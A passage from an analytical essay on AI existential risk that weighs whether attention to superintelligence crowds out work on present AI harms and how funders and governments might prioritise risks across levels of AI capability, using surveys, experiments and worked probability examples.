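Individual estimates are often higher. *Will AI kill us all* lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as putting the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. It also lists Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These people know the systems well, but people who already fear AI are more likely to work on its dangers and to speak out. Audiences can be just as unrepresentative. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between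 40 and 60 per cent.

Hinton called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10 per cent over the same period, but says in the same statement that "the risk from present models is low", as quoted in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. His estimate therefore depends almost entirely on systems that don't exist yet, and on how much safer developers can make them before they do.

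## Whether attention to superintelligence crowds out other risks

Warnings about superintelligence might do harm by drawing attention away from AI systems already in use, even if superintelligence is the worst danger AI could bring. Critics call this effect distraction, and arguments for giving more priority to AI short of superintelligence often rely on it.

In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews conducted before ChatGPT's release, participants said that stories about superintelligence might distract people from pressing current issues. One said that books like Bostrom's make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. The complaint became much more common in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside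 pandemics and nuclear war. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords later said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

### How distraction would work

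Critics who say that attention to superintelligence crowds out other risks often don't explain how. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), an essay in the magazine Noema, does describe a mechanism. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so attention tends to concentrate on one issue. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that making extinction by AI a global priority would take attention and money from AI's effects on workers, privacy, cybersecurity and biased decisions. They did not want research on existential risk to stop, and they expected some of it to be useful immediately.

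Attention is finite, so more of it for superintelligence means less for something else, but not necessarily for other AI risks. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends ten days a year on AI, all of them on systems already in use. If warnings about superintelligence take up four of those days, six are left for existing systems. But if the warnings lead the committee to spend twenty days on AI, eight of them on superintelligence, existing systems get twelve. The extra ten days then come from the committee's other subjects, such as farming or broadband.

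Richards and colleagues also worry about rules that work against each other. Limits on the open release of AI models might help prevent a rogue system, but they could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. This is a real objection, but it is separate from the concern about limited attention, because such a rule could do this harm even if legislators had unlimited time.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint into a formal argument to test its premises. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. If it has these effects, the argument goes, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

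Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible but consider the argument that attention to superintelligence crowds out other risks largely unsupported. The success of ChatGPT probably caused both the investment in AI and the fear of it. Executives are prominent in policy debates about most industries, and they usually play dangers down, as tobacco companies did. AI companies also have to respond to faults in their current products. Google, for example, withdrew an image generator in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

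Their reconstruction leaves out scarcity, the starting point of Richards and colleagues' argument. None of the four effects involves a committee running out of time or a foundation running out of money, so a critic could abandon all four and still argue that attention is finite. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. This doesn't invalidate their logic, but it is relevant when they judge how much evidence is enough.

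The critics have not produced much evidence either. El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that fear of superintelligence misdirects funding, helps dominant companies escape competition and privacy rules, and leads the public to accept present harms in order to avoid an apocalypse, but he does not measure any of these effects. Researchers would need to test the claim separately for public concern, news coverage, research and its funding, and law, since attention to superintelligence could crowd out other risks in one of these areas but not in the others.

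### Personal concern

The best evidence concerns what individuals worry about. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as either a threat to humanity's existence, a source of harm today or beneficial. A control group read no headlines. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

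The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Their rating of AI's ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

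One result does favour the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and after they corrected for testing so many, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051). The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The drop was therefore probably due to chance.

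The experiments showed participants five headlines once, whereas critics worry about the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also give every danger the highest rating, but legislators have to choose which bills to prioritize. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones, which is about as much as the results can support.

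Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, praised the study and said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought campaigners on the two kinds of risk had often benefited from each other's political efforts since 2023, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

Research on other dangers covers longer periods. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more concern about one threat means less about others. Covid-19 provided a test by suddenly giving everyone a new worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, their view of how serious climate change was did not change significantly, and on the fourth it fell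 by only 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Over the same period, the share of British tweets that mentioned climate fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that people in the United States, Italy and China also paid less attention to climate change as they paid more to covid-19, but did not worry less about the climate.

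Attention therefore seems to be scarcer than worry, but a danger that drops out of the news might gradually come to seem smaller. CU Boulder (2020) describes research in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening. The British survey took place only about three months into the pandemic, which may have been too early to show such a decline in worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a later review, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

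Competition between worries can also be one-sided. Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, used an ecological model of species that compete with or eat one another to analyze surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019. Growing concern about the environment often increased concern about the economy, but growing concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment. If worries about AI behave the same way, Hoes and Gilardi's finding may not hold in reverse. Concern about jobs could reduce fear of extinction even if fear of extinction leaves concern about jobs intact.

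### News coverage and public interest

Existential risk is a fairly small part of news coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news from 27 countries and found existential risks in 7.24 per cent of the articles and societal risks in 50.6 per cent. Privacy and discrimination, both counted as societal risks, each received nearly twice as much coverage as existential risk. The pattern predates the boom in generative AI. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles published in three leading American newspapers in the year before the boom and found more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures.

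*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers six countries. In the United States, misinformation featured in about a fifth of the articles in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. "AI systems safety, failures and limitations" was among the three least covered categories. In the widely used classification of AI risks that this name comes from, the category includes both systems that pursue their own goals and systems that fail because they are not good enough. People who fear superintelligence and people who fear unreliable automation may therefore both object that the press gives their concerns too little coverage.

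These percentages show how coverage was divided, but not whether one topic pushed another out. One way to check is to see what happened to interest in present harms when interest in existential risk suddenly rose. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis that tried to do this for the spring of that year, when an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Hinton left Google and the statement on extinction appeared. Google searches for well-known critics of the industry, such as Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, were mostly about as common afterwards as before, or more common. Several critics also gained Twitter followers more quickly.

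The same analysis used a statistical model to estimate the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in 14 other topics. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.

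The model is weak, as its author admits. It assumes that only general interest in AI influences both searches for existential risk and searches for the other topic. If newspapers covered extinction in May and a large copyright lawsuit in September, interest in the two topics would peak at different times, and the model could wrongly show one suppressing the other. Searches for copyright were in fact higher after the spring of 2023 than before it. The author works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about existential risk, so critics may prefer the raw counts, which also show little sign of a loss.

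Fear of extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

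Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand protection from catastrophic risks, including extinction, and advise campaigners to build that demand by talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. If campaigners take that advice, fear of superintelligence will increase attention to other harms. Critics might fairly ask whether such campaigners would keep supporting rules on jobs or chatbots that did nothing to prevent extinction.

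### Research and money

Researchers who work on the dangers of AI fall roughly into two groups. "AI safety" deals mainly with misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and "AI ethics" with discrimination, privacy and accountability. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers and overtook ethics. Whether ethics declined depends on the measure, as the table shows. Its last row is calculated from Silva's yearly totals and percentages.

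| AI ethics research in Silva's data | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Share of all accepted papers | 4.6% | 6.0% |
| Share of ethics and safety papers combined | about 90% | about 48% |

The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled and their share of conference papers rose slightly, so safety's gain in share came from other subjects. But ethics researchers used to write nine in ten of the papers on how AI could do harm and now write about half, so those who feel pushed aside are describing a real change. Paper counts can't show whether ethics would have grown even faster without competition from safety.

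Safety research is also a poor measure of attention to superintelligence. Silva's category includes work on interpreting models and protecting them against misuse, much of which applies to systems that people already use.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers: 2,874 purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group, and that 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the groups. But about half of the researchers with at least two papers had a mixed publication record, so the division is less sharp among individuals than in the network as a whole.

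Numbers like these depend on how researchers choose the papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, but these counts don't measure the size of the two fields. The ethics papers come from two conferences, while the safety papers come from an existing collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Some of the safety papers had not been peer reviewed.

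If AI safety and research on discrimination draw on different people, safety is less likely to be taking researchers away from discrimination. But a minister or funder who listens to one group may never hear from the other. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, record the complaint that people who worry about existential risk are better organised, recruit more students and have placed sympathisers in influential jobs. Some people who worry about existential risk deny that there is any imbalance.

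There is less evidence about funding. According to the 2023 analysis of searches, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. Foundations often decide on grants months in advance, so the 2023 grants may not reflect the debate of that spring. But in November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. In October 2025, ten foundations, under the name Humanity AI, promised $500 million over five years to make AI serve people better.

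These figures cover only a few organisations, not total funding on either side, but they suggest that the money comes from different sources. The largest private funders of work on existential risk are not the foundations that support the Algorithmic Justice League. A donor who would never have funded research on bias does not reduce its funding by supporting research on superintelligence. Competition is more likely over government grants and students who have not yet chosen a field.

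### Law in Europe and the United States

Crowding out is most plausible in lawmaking, because legislative time is scarce. The early evidence was mixed. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks covered existential or catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy and fairness. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic misuse.

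Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest AI models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive. He also worried about the burden on the state's AI companies. That year he signed several bills on deepfakes.

Events in Europe in 2026 look more like crowding out, because rules for ordinary AI systems were delayed while rules aimed partly at advanced ones went ahead. Under the European Union's AI Act, new duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses benefit claims, were due to begin in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission's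 powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models still took effect in August 2026 as planned. Those rules require developers of the most powerful models to assess risks including loss of control.

Attention to superintelligence is nevertheless a poor explanation for the delay. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. In July 2025, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause, and that November the Commission proposed the delay in a package meant to reduce the cost of digital regulation. European governments also feared falling behind American and Chinese competitors. The rules on general-purpose models did not depend on the missing standards, because developers already had a code of practice to follow. Enforcing those rules also takes little staff time away from the others, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models and national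 authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The amending law also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and certain intimate images, which are harms from systems in use now.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and other reports. It concerns how AI companies govern themselves, and does little for someone wrongly rejected by a landlord's software.

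But the accord didn't cause that person's lack of federal protection, because the administration had turned against such rules long before. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. His July 2025 AI plan called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this kind of policy to the power of the technology lobby and to the administration's own disposition, and they mention new campaign funds for electing legislators inclined to avoid regulating AI. The administration has not imposed binding rules on superintelligence either, so people who fear it have so far lost to the same opponents as people who fear ordinary software. The accord could still crowd out other rules if companies use it to argue that states don't need their own AI laws.

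Several states have legislated on both kinds of danger. Within two weeks in the autumn of 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and another that regulates companion chatbots. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. Laws on deployed systems can also run into trouble for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by automated systems in 2024, but in 2025, under pressure from businesses, it postponed the start from February to June 2026.

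Industry pressure explains these delays better than fear of superintelligence does, but the two could be connected. A company that expects to be regulated might prefer rules about distant dangers to rules about the products it sells today. Swoboda and colleagues think this would be a risky strategy, since a frightened public might demand stricter rules for current products too. The case for a connection would be much stronger if there were evidence that companies had offered to support rules about distant dangers in exchange for delaying rules about current products.

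### What specialists on existential risk cover

Specialists clearly don't neglect all AI systems short of superintelligence, though they could neglect some even if the public and legislators do not. Leading AI developers publish frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and require extra safeguards when a model crosses one. Silva notes that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model can cross a biological or cyber threshold without being close to superintelligent, and OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its highest category for cyber risk in September 2026. The thresholds therefore apply to many of the dangers from capable agents and from software that helps people make weapons.

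Unreliable automation gets far less attention. Silva finds that most frameworks have no threshold for a model that works worse for some racial groups or disadvantages Black users in housing, employment or criminal justice. The two exceptions are the frameworks of Nvidia and Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Nvidia's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

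The gap results from how thresholds are defined. A model crosses a threshold when it becomes able to do something new, but the danger from unreliable automation depends on what people use the system for, which the developer may not know when testing it before release. Thresholds are also badly suited to accumulated damage. If a hundred models each do slightly too little harm to trigger a safeguard, no safeguard operates, however much harm they do together.

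The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses more kinds of risk than the developers' frameworks, including unreliable systems, the labour market and threats to human autonomy alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But it covers only general-purpose AI, which excludes programs like those behind Robodebt and the 737 MAX crashes. It is also narrower than the 2025 edition, concentrating on emerging risks at the frontier of AI and omitting the earlier edition's separate sections on bias, privacy and the danger that many users depend on a few suppliers. The last omission matters most here because it concerns correlated failure.

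Research papers show a similar gap. In Silva's data, 11 per cent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. These figures partly reflect the method, in which language models had to put each paper in a single category. The definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial harm would nearly always have counted as ethics. The method does not so easily explain Silva's finding that 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated measurements. Such measurements can show how often a program makes mistakes, but not whether a tired caseworker will notice them.

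None of this proves that attention to superintelligence crowded out the other subjects. Specialists may leave flight software to aviation regulators and trading software to financial ones, which is reasonable as long as those regulators do their job. This division of labour works less well for damage that builds up across many sectors, since no single regulator is responsible for it. Pre-release tests would probably miss the misuse of authority even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

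Silva suggests that the specialists' choices could affect everyone else, because the frameworks influence which tests researchers build, and the available tests influence which research gets funded and published. This kind of crowding out would be slow, and it would change what researchers measure before it changed how many papers they write.

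## How to weigh priorities across levels of capability

What funders, governments and researchers should work on next depends on marginal value, which is how much the next unit of money or effort would reduce risk. The larger danger is therefore not always the right choice.

### What the next million buys

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, splits the value of extra spending on a problem into three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if the problem were fully solved. Tractability, which the group calls solvability, is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness reflects how little effort the problem gets now, and so how far an extra pound goes towards doubling that effort. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra pound.

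Extra money can reduce risk more when spent on a smaller danger, if that danger is more neglected. In an invented example, danger A has a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation, and the world spends £1 billion a year on it. Danger B has a 1 per cent chance, and the world spends £10 million a year. For both, each doubling of the budget removes a tenth of the remaining risk. An extra £10 million doubles the budget for B and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The same sum adds only 1 per cent to the budget for A and lowers the risk by about 0.015 points, so the money reduces risk between six and seven times as much when spent on B.

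Neglect is hard to measure because people often work on a problem while pursuing other aims. Few specialists on existential risk study unreliable automation, but aircraft engineers, bank supervisors and hospital safety staff do as part of their jobs. Extra funding for this work may therefore achieve less than we would expect from the small number of specialists. Commercial work also indirectly helps research on controlling AI, since companies want products that do what customers ask.

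The comparison also depends on how broadly one defines each problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one. "AI in nuclear warning systems" will therefore tend to look more pressing than "superintelligence", and "tests for deceptive models" more pressing than "faulty automation".

### Two dangers in sequence

All the numbers in the next example are illustrative. Limited systems come first and cause an existential catastrophe with probability p = 0.01. If humanity survives them, someone builds a superintelligence, which causes a catastrophe with probability q = 0.10. The chance of surviving both is

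(1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891.

One programme would halve p to 0.005, which raises the probability of survival to 0.8955, a gain of 0.0045. Another would cut q by a tenth, to 0.09, which raises it to 0.9009, a gain of 0.0099. The second gain is more than twice as large, even though the second programme makes a smaller proportional cut. Eliminating p would add only 0.009. But the first programme raises survival more per pound if it costs less than about 45 per cent as much as the second.

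So far the two dangers are unconnected. Now suppose that limited systems also do lasting damage with probability 0.3, for example by weakening governments or setting off an arms race. A damaged world copes less well with superintelligence, so q rises from 0.10 to 0.14. The chance of survival is then

0.99 × (0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.86) = 0.8791.

Halving both p and the chance of damage gives 0.995 × (0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.86) = 0.8895, a gain of 0.0104. Cutting both values of q by a tenth, to 0.09 and 0.126, gives 0.8902, a gain of 0.0111. The two programmes are now almost equal, and the first is better value if it costs about 6 per cent less. More than half of its gain comes from preventing damage that would not end civilisation by itself, which is what Ord calls a risk factor.

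A slightly stronger link reverses the ranking. If damage raised q to 0.15 instead of 0.14, the programme on limited systems would add 0.0119 and the programme on superintelligence 0.0114. Nobody has measured this link, and damage could instead lower q, since a frightening accident with an ordinary system might make governments more careful. If damage lowered q to 0.08, the programme on limited systems would add only 0.0015. That would be a poor reason to let accidents happen, since they hurt people, but it means we need evidence about the link.

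The example also makes it look easy to halve the damage. To do that, a single programme would have to reduce disinformation, job losses and mistrust between governments at once. Improving one kind of software would have a much smaller effect.

### Acting on small probabilities

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that people should not ignore a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. His title is a slogan for the safety rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average.

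Price argues that the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. An emergency room admits many people whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because sending home one person with a heart attack is a much worse mistake. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that people who want to set aside the existential risk from AI carry most of the burden of proof.

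He also describes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers warned the day before the launch that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI that could threaten the species, Price suggests a much stricter limit based on the commercial aviation standard of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights.

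It is unclear how to apply that limit to AI, because AI development has no equivalent of a single flight. The rule also can't rank dangers that all exceed the limit. Ord's one-in-a-thousand estimate for nuclear war is ten thousand times higher than Price's limit, and the dangers that Sotos and Kasirzadeh describe would probably exceed it too. A funder can therefore use the rule to justify taking both sides of the debate seriously, but not to choose between them. Price wants the same community to deal with short-term and long-term risks. The rule also applies to remedies, since a worldwide ban on advanced AI might require surveillance that carries a small chance of permanent dictatorship.

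A common objection is that someone could justify any demand by describing a large enough disaster, however unlikely. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". Price accepts that the worry is reasonable but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

The problem is difficult even in theory. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each exchange looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them her ticket is for an unimaginably long life and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so she almost certainly dies that night.

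Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to weigh tiny chances of enormous value has one of three unattractive features. Reckless theories imply that any certain good is worth giving up for a minuscule chance of something vast enough. Timid theories sometimes rule out a slight extra risk, however much larger the prize becomes. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concludes that formal decision theory is a tool that fails when the values are huge, and that people can then reasonably put it aside.

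Price's reply deals with the total risk, but a decision should be judged by how much it changes that risk. The change can be tiny even when the total risk is not. On the rough scale that 80,000 Hours uses, one extra person working on a fairly high-scoring problem lowers existential risk by 0.00001 per cent, or one in ten million. Someone choosing a career on that basis is relying on a very small chance of making a difference, but a government deciding whether to regulate an industry may not be. In the worked example, the programmes change the chance of survival by between about half a percentage point and one percentage point.

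### Probabilities nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, make a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that estimates of the risk of extinction by AI are guesses, because there are no past cases and no accepted theory to base them on. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

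A good record on other questions doesn't make these guesses reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster whose estimates are perfect except that they never go below 1 per cent, even for events that are far less likely. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than a perfect forecaster.

Such uncertainty can easily change the ranking in the worked example. If q is 0.03, the tournament experts' median, and the two dangers are unconnected, halving p adds 0.0049 and cutting q by a tenth adds 0.0030. But p is just as uncertain. If both probabilities were a third of their original values, the programme on superintelligence would again do about twice as much good as the other.

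Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because a state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their argument conflicts with Price's less than it seems to, because the two are partly about different actions. Taking a danger seriously enough to study it requires little sacrifice, while banning a technology requires a lot, so it makes sense to demand less evidence for the first. The arguments do conflict when a restriction that requires great sacrifice would work only if a government imposed it before the evidence was clear.

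They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented on the essay that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of this claim either. Their policy advice is easier to accept. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The same reader added that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

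### Planning under deep uncertainty

Decision researchers call it "deep uncertainty" when people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) quotes a similar definition and notes that some planners respond by looking for options that work reasonably well in many possible futures, rather than the option that works best in one.

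In the worked example, the most uncertain quantity may be the amount by which damage from limited systems raises q. The table also includes a shared programme that does half as much against each danger. It cuts p and the chance of damage by a quarter, and both values of q by a twentieth. All three programmes cost the same.

| Value of q after damage | Gain from programme on limited systems | Gain from programme on superintelligence | Gain from shared programme |
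|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no link) | 0.0045 | 0.0099 | 0.0072 |
| 0.14 | 0.0104 | 0.0111 | 0.0106 |
| 0.20 (strong link) | 0.0193 | 0.0129 | 0.0157 |

The shared programme is never the best or worst choice. At worst it gains 0.0036 less than the best choice, while the other two can fall short by 0.0054 and 0.0064. Someone who wants to avoid a serious mistake should therefore choose it. But *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview, lists as an error choosing a plan that minimises regret over one that maximises impact. If the three rows are equally likely, the shared programme has the lowest average gain, at 0.0112, compared with 0.0114 for limited systems and 0.0113 for superintelligence. This difference is very small, but it would be larger if the shared programme were less effective.

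Governments can also plan around what they would need to be able to do in a crisis. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual method of ranking risks by likelihood and impact. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not anticipate a disease that spreads from people without symptoms, as covid-19 does.

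Their alternative starts with varied scenarios covering biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and extreme concentration of power. Raters then judge whether each government capability, such as shutting down a deployed model, would be usable, effective and irreplaceable in each scenario. A government can use these ratings to look for capabilities that help in many scenarios, or ones needed only in the worst.

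In a pilot, international joint action and the ability to mobilise institutions quickly ranked near the top under most decision rules. But mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed AI system. The capabilities needed only in existential scenarios were those for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. This suggests combining broad preparations with a short list of specialised ones. The evidence is weak, though. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and says its ranking is tentative. The scenarios also leave out ordinary faulty automation, so we can't tell from the pilot whether preparing for severe AI crises would help with failures like Robodebt.

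### When to do the work

Humanity has to survive earlier dangers to face later ones, which is a reason to start with those that may come first. Cotton-Barratt (2023) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should prefer earlier work and risks that might arrive early, because there will be no time to deal with those risks later. He applies the argument to AI itself, and suggests that people may be doing too little about the possibility that it arrives soon, even though he considers that relatively unlikely. So although the argument seems to favour work on limited systems, a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within five years could deserve more than 10 per cent of the effort now, since work on the later cases can wait.

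Some work can't wait even if the danger is distant. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord examined which kinds of effort are worth more early on. Research that has to happen in a fixed order needs an early start, because adding people later can't shorten it. Changing the direction of a field is also easier before it has grown. But people working far in advance can't see the details of the problem and may solve the wrong one. Ord recommended putting more effort over the following decade into choosing directions and building up the field. That decade is over, and detailed technical work is easier now that there are capable agents to study.

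*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total risk if the danger from superintelligence is high compared with other existential risks, and to increase it if that danger is low. Suppose a one-year delay gives researchers time to lower q from 0.10 to 0.098. The chance of surviving superintelligence then rises from 0.900 to 0.902, a relative increase of about 0.22 per cent. If the other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence would have removed carry a risk above 0.22 per cent in the extra year, the delay does more harm than good. Someone who thinks limited systems are extremely dangerous may therefore have less reason to support a pause that applies only to superintelligence.

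Since nobody knows when AI will have transformative effects, Ord's *Broad Timelines* emphasises the whole portfolio of work. One group can prepare for a breakthrough next year while another starts a research programme that will take fifteen years. It would be wasteful for every organisation to plan for the same date, even if that date were a sensible guess.

### Harms that count in their own right

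A programme that reduces wrongful debts or job losses should get credit for that as well as for any effect on existential risk. How much credit depends on one's values. 80,000 Hours, which gives great weight to future generations, tentatively treats a 0.01 per cent reduction in extinction risk as equal to saving ten million years of healthy life every year. In the linked version of the worked example, the two programmes differ by about 0.07 percentage points. At that rate, the programme on limited systems would have to save nearly 70 million years of healthy life annually to make up the difference.

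If the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, the same gap is equivalent to more than five million deaths, so this result does not come only from valuing distant generations. Present harms can still determine which of two programmes takes priority when the programmes are nearly equal in value, or when the probability estimates are too weak to support a small difference between them.

Some duties don't fit this calculation. A government that wrongly takes money from benefit claimants owes it back, even if its officials could reduce existential risk more by working on something else.

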